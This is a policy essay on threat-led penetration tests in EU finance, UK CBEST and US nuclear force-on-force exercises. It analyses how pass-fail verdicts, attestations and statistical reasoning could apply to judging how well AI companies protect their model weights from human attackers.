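In a threat-led penetration test, testers covertly attack a financial firm's live systems, imitating the attackers that current intelligence suggests the firm should expect. Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act require a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how the tests are run and which firms must take part. These are firms whose failure could do wide damage, such as the largest banks, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. The procedure mirrors TIBER-EU, but the ECB (2025) reminds banks that only the act and its technical standards are legally binding.

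| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The authority notifies the bank, which proposes what to test | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence | An outside firm studies the bank and its likely attackers | About 4 weeks |
| Planning | The testers work out how to reach each objective | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | The testers attack live systems in secret | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | Attackers and defenders write up the attack and go through it together | Up to 10 weeks |
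| Closure | The bank submits a summary and a remediation plan, and the authority issues an attestation | Up to 8 weeks for the bank's documents, once the authority has checked both sides' reports |

The objectives are called flags, and the bank proposes them before the attack. It must state whether each flag concerns the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of a system. Copying customer records would be a confidentiality flag, and changing the recipient of a payment would be an integrity flag. The bank must also list all its critical functions and explain why it left any of them out of the test. Both its management body and the authority must approve this document. An AI company could explain in the same way why a test covers its public service but not its research cluster.

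The intelligence firm looks for whatever a real attacker might find, including leaked passwords, staff posts on social media and information for sale on the dark web. It then proposes scenarios, and the bank picks at least three. Together these must include attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality. One scenario may be speculative, so the test can include methods that nobody has used yet.

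The bank's defenders don't know about the test. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and manages it under a code name. If a defender notices the intruders, the control team keeps the alarm from escalating and proposes a way to continue the test in secret.

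Testers who get stuck can ask the control team for a leg-up, such as a login or information about an internal system. The ECB justifies this by pointing out that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. Testers may need a leg-up because time is short or because the bank has defended itself well. The control team isn't supposed to hand over a flag or switch off a defence.

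After the attack, the testers report which flags they reached, which routes failed and what help they had. The defenders compare this with their logs and list the steps they detected. Both sides then replay the attack and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They can also explore problems the test didn't reach. Finally, the bank writes a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing.

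### What the attestation certifies

The attestation certifies only that the bank and its testers followed the rules. In the template from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority attests that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements". The template has fields for the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and the papers that the authority examined, but not for the flags the testers captured. The Commission's list of required contents doesn't include flags either. A bank can therefore receive the same attestation however many flags the testers captured.

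A bank can miss out on an attestation if the test's rules are breached, for example by a leak about the test, and the regulation requires control teams to plan for this risk. Neither the regulation nor TIBER-EU sets a pass mark for the bank's defence.

Under TIBER-EU, the authority approves the remediation plan before it issues the attestation, so a bank can hold a valid attestation before it has fixed the weaknesses. This does no harm if people use the attestation as intended, which is mainly to let authorities in other countries accept a test instead of repeating it. But the attestation would be misleading as evidence that the bank is secure. Outside auditors hired under the White House accord could cause the same confusion if they certified that an audit had taken place without saying what it found.

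The invented exercise shows how far apart the two things are. If it ended on day 11, the company would get no attestation under the EU rules, because the attack phase lasted less than 12 weeks. If the exercise ran for 12 weeks with the same results, and everyone followed the other rules, the company would get one even though 0.72 TB had left. The testers' report would include something like this:

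| Flag | Concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read plaintext weights | Confidentiality | Reached on day 9 |
| Send out 0.5 TB of the surrogate | Confidentiality | Reached 11.1 hours into the transfer |
| Send out the full 2 TB | Confidentiality | Not reached |
| Get an altered checkpoint into a released model | Integrity | Not reached, if the company releases a clean version |

Each row has a yes-or-no answer, so a threat-led test has many failure criteria, but the organisers have no rule for combining the rows into an overall result. A government that wanted a verdict could keep the whole European procedure and choose one flag in advance, with the company failing if the testers capture it.

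### What British tests have found

The United Kingdom's version is called CBEST. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, divides a test into initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. Closure consists of remediation, a debrief and supervision.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* combines the findings of 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic. Firms had left systems unpatched and had not separated important systems from the rest of the network. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling.

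Some of the findings apply directly to weight theft. Firms with poorly tuned monitoring were less able to catch an attack early, and the weaknesses included poor detection of data exfiltration. Where firms didn't inspect network traffic properly, attackers could hide in connections that looked legitimate. An AI company with the same faults might not notice a slow leak of its weights for a long time.

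The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, but that total is a poor measure of how secure the 13 firms were. Some tactics, such as collecting employees' names from public sources, do no harm alone, while a single successful one at the end of an attack could be disastrous. Readers can't tell from the total how many firms would have lost something vital. The number of flags captured without help would be far more informative.

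The weaknesses also keep coming back. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* had reported that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices. Different firms may have taken part in different years, and a good test team will nearly always find something, so the recurrence doesn't prove that firms ignore findings when they can't fail. The Bank of England blames quick repairs that don't fix the underlying cause. It advises firms to check that a repair works and has reduced their exposure, not just that someone has made it.

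### The nuclear regulator gives up its labels

Losing a mock attack had little formal consequence for a nuclear plant. The NRC treated the loss as a minor finding, which the plant had to correct.

In February 2026 the agency's staff nevertheless proposed dropping "effective" and "ineffective". They argued that the terms had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenario planning, and that artificial features of an exercise, such as simulated weapons and pauses in the action, could distort the result. Under the proposal, losing an exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself. Inspectors would still assess other deficiencies, and the plant would still have to correct its weaknesses.

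The staff also listed drawbacks. They expected some people to see the change as making plants less accountable, since the NRC would no longer issue violations for the outcome of an exercise. A related proposal would let plants write more of the scenarios, and the staff worried that these might vary in quality and cause new disputes with the regulator. The prospect of new disputes is a weakness because both proposals were meant to reduce conflict.

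The nuclear industry supported the change. In comments that the staff quoted, its representatives welcomed a model that emphasises better protective strategies "rather than 'pass/fail' outcomes". They may be right, but they have an interest in the change because the companies they represent would no longer receive failing results.

The NRC's commissioners said in their April decision that the new purpose of exercise outcomes was "learning and correcting any weaknesses". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, predicted in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that without labels, both sides would think about what they could gain from an exercise instead of who had won.

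In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the most prominent critic of the decision, condemned its plan to phase out NRC-led exercises but did not mention the labels. The best available arguments against removing the labels therefore come from the NRC's own staff.

Nobody can yet say whether exercises are better without labels. Groom expected the change to begin within a few months. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), last updated in May, doesn't mention it, and in late August the inspection manual still contained the chapter with the three old categories.

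Without formal NRC decisions about exercise outcomes, Congress and the public would have a harder time noticing if performance fell again. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because the NRC would stop making these decisions. That report is the source of the yearly counts of ineffective exercises since 2018. Lyman's failure rate for the 1990s also depends on someone having decided who won each exercise.

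### How a verdict changes behaviour

Leg-ups, such as information or logins given to testers, are the clearest example of why reporting findings without a verdict encourages candour. The people who grant them work for the bank being tested. When the bank can't fail, they have good reason to be generous, and the ECB reports that banks learn more when they give testers more relevant information. In a pass-fail test, every login they hand over would bring their employer closer to failing, so they might comply with the rules slowly, though they would probably still comply.

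The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities to consider barring test managers from supervising the same bank while the test is under way. But supervisors receive the findings afterwards and work with the test managers to interpret them, so a bank that reveals a serious weakness will eventually have to answer for it, even without a verdict.

A company that can't fail the test should also be more willing to face an attacker that will probably beat it. Such tests are valuable because beating a weak attacker reveals little about where a defence would break. The NRC's experience gives this argument some support, since plants argued with inspectors about scenarios even though losing led to only a minor finding. A company would have far more reason to argue if failure could delay the release of its best model.

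The NRC's plans don't provide a clean test of the idea, however. The industry also supports the planned limit on scenario difficulty, which would use a scoring method modelled on the Department of Energy's. If plants objected to hard scenarios only because they might lose, removing the labels would make the limit unnecessary. They evidently have other objections, and the staff justify the limit by saying that scenarios should be reasonable for a private security force to defend against.

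Removing the verdict doesn't end disputes either. Testers still have to rate the severity of each finding, and a severe finding may cost the company money and embarrass it. People can then argue over whether a weakness is critical or merely serious, instead of whether the company failed.

The best argument for a verdict is that officials have to define failure before anyone knows the result. Suppose a government receives 40 findings about a company that wants to release a model next week. The company will say it can fix most of them quickly, and officials will have to decide how many are too many. They will still reach a verdict, but under pressure and with a particular company in mind. If they had written the failure criterion beforehand, they would have less room to adjust it to suit the company.

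Verdicts also help people who can't see the evidence. The ECB warns that detailed test results could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, so the public will never read the 40 findings. A government can reveal that a company failed without explaining how to break in. Attackers would still learn which company to try, so officials might wait to announce the failure until the company has made repairs. The NRC avoided this problem by publishing totals without naming the sites, but if the government tested only four AI companies, totals would barely hide which ones failed.

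Pass-fail verdicts are less useful for comparing companies than they may seem, because a result depends on the attack as well as the company's security. European testers design each attack around a particular bank, which makes the attack more realistic but the results harder to compare. To rank AI companies, a government would have to give up some of that realism and put them all through the same test.

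### When training or release depends on the result

The European rules work without a verdict because little depends on one. A bank whose testers capture a flag must explain the weakness and plan a repair, but it stays open. A reactor also keeps running when its defenders lose an exercise, and in both cases the authorities mainly want to know what to fix.

A law or a company's own safety policy could require more. Suppose a rule allowed a company to train models above a certain capability only if it protected their weights at SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Someone would then have to decide, yes or no, whether the company met SL3 before training began. The exercise would need a failure criterion, because a list of findings doesn't settle that question and an attestation that the test followed the rules covers only how the test was run.

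A company that failed would not have to be banned permanently. The test team has stolen only a surrogate, so the company can repair its defences and try again before any real weights are at risk. The retest could concentrate on the route that worked and give the team some freedom to look for a way around the repair. If the team repeated exactly the same attack, the company could pass by blocking one address or closing one account.

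The European timetable, though, is too slow for a verdict on a single model to be useful. A bank that used all the time allowed, with an attack of the minimum length, would take more than 60 weeks from notification to its final documents, not counting the authority's checks. A company that released a new model every four months would have released three more by then. It makes more sense to tie the verdict to the environment that holds the weights, for a fixed period, and to cancel it if the company makes a major change to that environment.

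Officials can also act before the final documents are ready, because they know the company has failed as soon as the team captures the decisive flag and the organisers confirm it. They could block training that day and leave the replay and the repair plan for later. To pass, the company would have to hold out until the attack phase ended.

A rule about model weights should not extend a company's pass to environments that the organisers left out of the test. The European practice of listing every function and justifying each omission would help, because a company that can fail has a motive to exclude its weakest system.

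### Combining a verdict with findings

The simplest way to combine a verdict with findings is to have one absolute failure criterion and graded findings for everything else. The old nuclear scheme was close to this, but a plant that lost a complete target set received only a minor finding, so failing the absolute criterion had little consequence.

Adding up the findings would not replace an absolute criterion. If a critical finding is worth ten points and a minor one is worth one, a company whose weights the team stole through a single critical flaw scores 10. A company that kept its weights safe but had 15 minor password problems scores 15 and looks worse.

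For a rule about training or release, the organisers could combine the verdict with a duty to repair:

| Did the defence hold? | Critical findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | All repaired and checked | Go ahead |
| Yes | Some still open | Wait for the repairs |
| No | All repaired and checked | Wait for a successful retest |
| No | Some still open | Repair, then retest |

The combined scheme makes the decision less sensitive to a badly chosen limit. With a volume limit of 2 TB, the company in the invented exercise passes, but under the combined scheme it would still have to wait because the team read plaintext weights, which would be a critical finding.

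Any finding that can delay a release is in effect a small verdict. The company would contest every critical rating and be less candid, although findings are supposed to encourage candour. Organisers can limit this problem by writing a short list, before the test, of events that always count as critical. The list would include reading plaintext weights and might include gaining control of the system that issues the keys. All other findings would go into the remediation plan with a deadline but would not affect the release, so the company could discuss them frankly.

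Another approach is to end the scored part of the exercise at the first leg-up. Anything the red team achieves afterwards produces only findings, so the control team can be generous with further help. A foothold included in the test plan from the outset would not end the scored part.

The control team could abuse this arrangement by granting a leg-up early, while the company was still holding off the attackers. The organisers should therefore set a minimum length for the scored part and decide themselves when it ends. European authorities already have to approve leg-ups, so this would extend their role only modestly.

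Governments could also hold separate exercises for learning and for qualification. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed rounds, which begin by giving the attackers every advantage, would suit learning. A company could lose all of them without consequence and then face a scored attack under fixed conditions. This is the cleanest solution, but it roughly doubles the cost. The defenders may also learn the test team's habits during the unscored rounds, so a different team should carry out the scored attack.

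Finally, a government could judge the company's repairs instead of its defence. NRC staff modelled part of their proposal on emergency drills, in which the regulator emphasises whether a plant identifies its own deficiencies. An AI company could fail for missing the deadline on a critical repair, or for overlooking a weakness that the test team had exploited. This criterion would reward honesty and discourage the superficial fixes that the Bank of England complains about. But it would be too weak to decide whether a company may train a dangerous model, because a company could lose its weights in every exercise and still pass by explaining well how it happened.

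## What one passed test shows about a named attacker

Suppose a government team attacks an AI company for 12 weeks and never manages to read plaintext weights. Officials would like to conclude that the company can protect its weights from a particular attacker, such as a criminal group at RAND's OC3 or a state running an OC4 operation. They can do so only if four premises hold:

1. The team was about as capable as that attacker.
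2. The team tried what the attacker would try.
3. The defenders behaved as they do on an ordinary day.
4. One result is a good guide to the next.

The test also needs a sensible failure criterion, because a pass under a 2 TB volume limit would give little reassurance about any attacker.

### Whether the team matched the attacker

Ten testers working for 12 weeks put in about 2.3 person-years, roughly what RAND expects of a criminal group at OC3. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, puts in more than 40 times as much labour, and an OC5 operation puts in thousands of person-years.

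Gekker and colleagues think companies can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, though often at a high price. They say no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so conventional tests give little assurance about the most capable states. This is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it is more believable because those from Irregular might be expected to claim more for their own company's tests. Companies often make the tests even less like real attacks by giving the testers too little money or forbidding some kinds of attack.

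A team from an intelligence agency could come closer to the named attacker's ability. But the agency may not want to use the best software flaws it has kept secret in an exercise, because the company's logs could reveal them. The team would then be weaker than the agency, and probably weaker than a foreign agency in a real attack.

The result of a test depends on how long the attackers have as well as how skilled they are. The *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting about computer assurance describes an experiment, presented by a researcher from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in which students tried to break into a system. The times they took to break in appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. If so, the chance of a breach in the next hour stayed the same however long the students had been trying. A one-hour test would have ended without a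 breach 78% of the time, while a 24-hour test would almost always have produced one.

If the same pattern held, a company whose weights take a given team a year to reach on average would have a 79% chance of passing a 12-week test by that team, but an equally skilled attacker with a full year would have a 63% chance of success. At 95% confidence, a single 12-week pass rules out only average times shorter than about four weeks. Real attackers probably do better once they have learned their way around the network, which makes a short test even less informative about an attacker who has more time.

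### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a site is weak, meaning that the named attacker would usually get the weights. The test team has a 5% chance of breaching a strong site and a chance *w* of breaching a weak one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the site is weak after a pass is

$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-w)}{0.5\,(1-w) + 0.5 \times 0.95}$$

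The result depends heavily on *w*, which measures how well the team stands in for the attacker:

| Team's chance of breaching a weak site | Chance the site is weak after a pass | Chance the site is weak after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A team that breaches 30% of weak sites fails to breach the other 70%, so officials should expect a pass whether the site is weak or strong. A pass lowers their estimate of the probability that the site is weak only from 50% to 42%. A breach raises it from 50% to 86%, because the team is six times as likely to breach a weak site as a strong one. Officials would need seven or eight independent passes against this team to learn as much as they would from one pass against a team that breaches 90% of weak sites.

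Whether a site counts as "weak" depends on the attacker. A ten-person test team may breach 90% of the sites that a criminal group could steal weights from, but only 10% of the sites that a state's OC5 operation could steal them from, because the team can't find or use the flaws in most of those. A pass would then be good evidence that a site can keep out the criminal group, but almost no evidence that it can keep out the OC5 operation.

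A breach isn't conclusive either. In the middle row, there is still a 14% chance that the site is strong and the team was lucky. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Officials who had put the chance that the site was weak at 10% would raise it to only 40% after that breach. But a breach also reveals a route that the company can close, while a pass may not show why the team failed.

### Routes the attacker would choose

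RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, and a test team has time to try only a few. Suppose a company has five possible routes to its weights. An attacker has a 2% chance of success on each of four well-defended routes and a 60% chance on the fifth, a badly defended supplier connection. A team that picks one route at random will get through 13.6% of the time. An attacker who studies the company first will find the supplier connection and get through 60% of the time.

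Repeating the test doesn't reliably fix this. The company has a 23% chance of passing ten such tests in a row, which might make its officials very confident in a defence that a careful attacker would usually beat.

Real attacks can mislead in the same way. Herley (2016) says in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that attackers might leave a vulnerability alone because they haven't found it or because another way in is easier. A company that has never lost data through its supplier connection may have an easier way in elsewhere, and closing it could send attackers to the supplier connection instead.

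Organisers can narrow the gap by letting the team study the company and choose its own attack routes. Even then, the team will tend to choose what it is good at. Software specialists will look for software flaws and may never discover that the helpdesk resets passwords for any caller who sounds upset. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to ensure that different exercises use different attack strategies, which would help if the organisers also changed the team. Some routes, such as extorting an employee, will stay closed to any team, and a pass is no evidence of protection against them.

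### Defenders on an ordinary day

A secret test is the best way to see how the defenders work on an ordinary day, and Gekker and colleagues ask for specifications to set out when testers may work without the security team's knowledge. The team may still find out, so organisers could compare the company's behaviour during the exercise with its behaviour in the weeks before. If the company had twice its usual staff on the night shift, or investigated alarms that it normally ignores, the result doesn't show how it would perform in an ordinary week.

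The result also stops applying once the company makes a major change to its defences, so organisers should record the systems and staffing they tested.

### How many passes officials would need

Assume now that the team is a perfect match for the attacker and that every test is independent of the others and comparable with them. If the chance of a breach in each test is *p*, the chance of no breach in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* passes would happen only 5% of the time:

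$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests without a breach | 95% upper bound on the chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

One passed test can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the team would breach the defence 19 times out of 20. This doesn't mean that the true chance of a breach is likely to be that high.

Even after 59 passes, the risk of theft could still be substantial. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If each test lasted 12 weeks, running 59 of them one after another would take more than 13 years, and the weights would be obsolete by then.

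Real tests are also less informative than the table suggests. If the same team returns with the same tools, it will miss the same flaws, so a second pass may add almost nothing to the first. In an extreme case, the 30% team breaches three weak sites in ten because it knows how to exploit the flaws at those three but not at the other seven. A company with one of those seven sites would pass every time the team returned. Ten such passes would lower the estimated probability that the site is weak from 50% to only 42%, compared with about 5% if the tests were independent.

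If the company repairs its defences between tests, the results become less comparable because the later tests measure a different defence. Leaving the defences unrepaired would keep the results comparable but waste the tests.

### One nuclear exercise or two

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had its own dispute about how many exercises are enough. In 2018 its commissioners asked for inspections with one NRC-led exercise instead of two, and a closer inspection of one of the exercises that each plant runs itself. The change took effect on 1 January 2026. A month later, NRC staff asked to go back to two NRC-led exercises.

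The staff argued that a single exercise could end quickly, use only one line of attack and give most of the guards little to do. Inspectors might also give too much weight to its artificial features. With two exercises, they could watch the guards respond to different scenarios. If bad weather or a mistake spoiled one, they would still have the other and might avoid a return visit. The second exercise would take only about 32 hours of inspectors' time out of a total of 144 to 208, because the mock attackers, laser equipment and military advisers would already be on site.

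Several industry representatives thought one NRC exercise and one observed plant exercise were sufficient, and some commenters called the proposal a potential regression. Others preferred two exercises in one visit over two separate inspections.

In April the NRC's commissioners kept one exercise per inspection. The only reason they gave in their decision was that this was "consistent with current practice". They also kept the inspection of a plant-run exercise, so inspectors will still watch two exercises at each site during the current three-year cycle. After that, the NRC is to observe only one exercise, run by the plant. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the change will work.

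The upper bounds give little support to either side, since 95% and 78% are both too high to reassure anyone. The staff had a better reason for wanting two exercises: they would see more of the defence. That reason applies equally to an AI company. A second exercise is most useful if it tests something new, such as an attack that starts with an insider when the first came from outside.

The NRC can also learn from many plants at once. In 2025, two of 33 exercises were ineffective, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 20% for the average failure rate. One failure in 17 exercises would raise the upper bound to 29%. The average is weak evidence about any particular plant, and a government can't calculate a similar average for AI developers because only a handful of companies have weights that need this much protection.

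### A cap on how hard the scenario can be

The NRC staff plan a scoring method for nuclear exercises that would cap how many attributes of the design basis threat one scenario could include. A working group recommended adapting the Department of Energy's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix. The group's parent committee includes the NRC, the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

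An invented version shows what a cap does:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Insider who disables alarms | 4 |
| Vehicle bomb | 4 |
| Second attacking group | 3 |
| Explosives for breaching walls | 2 |
| Silenced weapons | 1 |

With a cap of 8, the organisers could combine the insider with the vehicle bomb, or the second group with explosives and silenced weapons. They could never use all five, which would score 14. A plant might win every permitted exercise and still lose to an attack that used all five, because the insider could switch off the alarms just as the bomb opened a way in for two groups.

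The staff argue that the cap would focus exercises on the attributes that intelligence suggests are most probable, and would exclude overly complex scenarios, which they think make exercises less realistic. They may be right that an attack with every attribute at once is unlikely. But a plant has to defend against the whole design basis threat, so a pass under the cap is evidence about only part of what the regulation requires.

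The industry that would face the easier scenarios is also drafting the method. The Nuclear Energy Institute planned to submit a draft in February, but the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting between the two for 22 April about a submission that was still planned. In June the NRC issued a new force-on-force procedure. The notice announcing it, *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-026* (2026), doesn't mention a scoring method.

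A points system does make exercises easier to compare. Ten passes at 8 points are easier to interpret than ten passes against attackers of unknown difficulty. An AI test could keep this advantage and avoid the main drawback by using the score as a minimum. The organisers would give points for staff, time, secret software flaws, insider access and physical entry, and a test would count as evidence about an OC4 attacker only if it reached a set total. They would have to publish the total with the verdict.

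### Whether any test can show that weights are secure

Some people would say that no amount of testing can show that a defence will stop a named attacker. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, makes the general argument that nobody can observe that a theft will never happen. A successful attack shows that a defence was insecure, but a quiet period may mean only that the attack hasn't come yet. Herley had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

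His argument implies that a single theft can refute the claim that a set of security measures is enough, but nothing can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary. Refuting that claim would require finding a company that lacks the measure and is known to be secure, and no observation can establish that a company is secure. If a company with six layers of security passed every test, experts could still insist that it needed eight. Companies therefore have reasons to add measures after every breach but never get a reason to remove one.

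Passing a mock attack doesn't prove that a company can stop every OC4 operation, though a single breach would disprove it. RAND's claim that an SL4 company can likely thwart *most* such operations is harder to test, because a company that loses its weights in one exercise can always call that an exception.

Herley accepts that a security claim is testable if it states a time limit and the conditions under which it should hold. For example, the claim "Ten people with these tools will not read the weights within 12 weeks" can be settled by a single test with those ten people. He warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because whoever uses them can always argue that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A company could use "a sophisticated state actor" in the same way, so a test report should instead give the attacker's staff, money, time and starting access.

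Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) think this whole debate relies on an outdated idea of science. Their paper, *Practicing a Science of Security*, responds to a later survey of the field, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, rather than to the 2016 paper. They object that scientists rarely test a single logical statement and discard it over one contrary observation. Meteorologists can't create hurricanes under controlled conditions, and doctors combine trials with case studies and knowledge of how a disease works. Spring and colleagues also reject the survey's view that refuting evidence is always definitive. The misconfigured router in the UK AI Security Institute's trial supports this last point, since a breach that depended on such an accident would be weak evidence against the rest of the network.

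Their approach suggests asking why the test team failed. If the logs show that the outbound limit kept every transfer to its set rate, officials can expect that explanation to apply to other attackers who use the same link. If the team ran out of ideas, officials have much less reason to expect other attackers to fail.

Herley is right that a pass can't prove security, but a government deciding whether a company may train a model only needs to know whether the risk is low enough. A pass against the 90% team lowers the chance that the site is weak from 50% to about 10%, which could reasonably change that decision. Herley also accepts that probabilities are useful in practice, because real attackers have limited knowledge and usually lose something by changing their methods.

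### What stronger evidence would look like

Giving the testing team advantages is probably the cheapest way to make a pass more informative. For OC5-level tests, Gekker and colleagues suggest insider credentials, physical access, knowledge of how the systems work, and the kind of network access an attacker might gain through an unknown software flaw. They also want the test specifications to state the budget and the person-years of elite expertise, so that a company can't meet them with a token effort.

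Suppose these advantages let the team breach 99% of weak sites, but also 60% of strong ones. A pass then lowers the chance that the site is weak from 50% to about 2%, while a breach raises it only to 62%. This reverses the usual pattern, in which failures are more informative than passes. But only about one test in five will end in a pass, and many strong sites will fail. The advantages also can't substitute for a technique that none of the organisers has imagined, so some doubt about OC5 attackers will remain.

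Testing components separately provides evidence about defences that a full attack may never reach, such as a limit on outbound data at a company whose logins keep the attackers out. Herley compares such backup defences to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Testers who are given initial access can attack the outbound limit directly.

Component tests are also easy to repeat. A program could try 299 different ways of sending data past the limit over a few nights, whereas running 299 full mock attacks would be infeasible. If none of the 299 methods worked, the upper bound on the success rate of such methods would be just under 1%, provided the 299 were a fair sample and didn't all share the same flaw.

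For some components, a company might do better than sampling. Gekker and colleagues propose formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has a certain property, such as that a network can't send out more than a specified amount of data. Such a proof covers every possible transfer over that network, including ones that no tester would think of. But it holds only under its assumptions. It doesn't cover data carried out on a portable drive, and it may fail if the actual hardware differs from the engineers' description of it.

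Someone then has to explain how the pieces fit together. An assurance case is a written argument that does this. According to *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, it starts from a claim that people can evaluate as true or false, and may divide the claim into sub-claims. Arguments explain how the evidence supports each one, and they can include assumptions and judgments. For the claim that an OC4 attacker can't take 0.5 TB of weights within a year, part of the case might look like this:

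| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows where every plaintext copy is | An independent search of all its storage | A forgotten copy on a supplier's server |
| The network can't send out 0.5 TB in a year | 299 failed transfers and a proof about the limiter | A second link that bypasses the limiter |
| Nobody can carry out a drive unnoticed | 20 mock attempts by people with staff badges | Guards who recognise the testers |
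| The defences still work when someone attacks them together | A passed mock attack | A team much weaker than an OC4 attacker |

The pass is now only one piece of evidence, and readers can see what it contributes and where gaps remain. For example, if all 20 attempts to carry a drive out of the facility failed, the upper bound on the chance of success would still be 14%.

A company that writes its own assurance case will naturally look for evidence in its favour, so the government should pay someone else to write the best case against it. Assurance cases are also hard to make both persuasive and cost-effective, as Andrew Moore of the US Naval Research Laboratory said at the 1996 meeting, according to the *Conference Report*.

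### Four claims after a pass

Suppose the company from the opening example passes its 12-week test. The ten testers started with an ordinary employee's account and tried three routes to the public servers and the research cluster. The company could reasonably make two claims:

- "In a 12-week test, ten testers who started with an employee's account and used the listed tools did not read plaintext weights on our public servers or research cluster."
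- "The test makes it less likely that a ten-person criminal group could read those weights by the three routes tested, as long as our defences stay the same."

The first claim describes what happened, and anyone with access to the testers' logs can check it. The claim about criminals is an inference that is only as strong as the match between the testers and the criminals, so the organisers should publish their estimate of how often the team would breach a weak site. If that estimate is 30%, "less likely" means a fall from 50% to 42%.

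The same test would not support either of these claims:

- "We have reached SL4, because a government team failed to steal our weights."
- "The chance that someone will steal our weights in the coming year is below 5%."

SL4 concerns operations by 100 people over a year, and the test team had about a fortieth of that labour. The team tried only three routes, and it never tested the company's other environments or the employees who have permission to read the weights.

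Establishing the 5% figure would take 59 independent, comparable passes, and even then it would apply only to a single attack by an attacker like the test team. The chance of a theft over a year also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how good they are. The company can't learn any of this from a mock attack.
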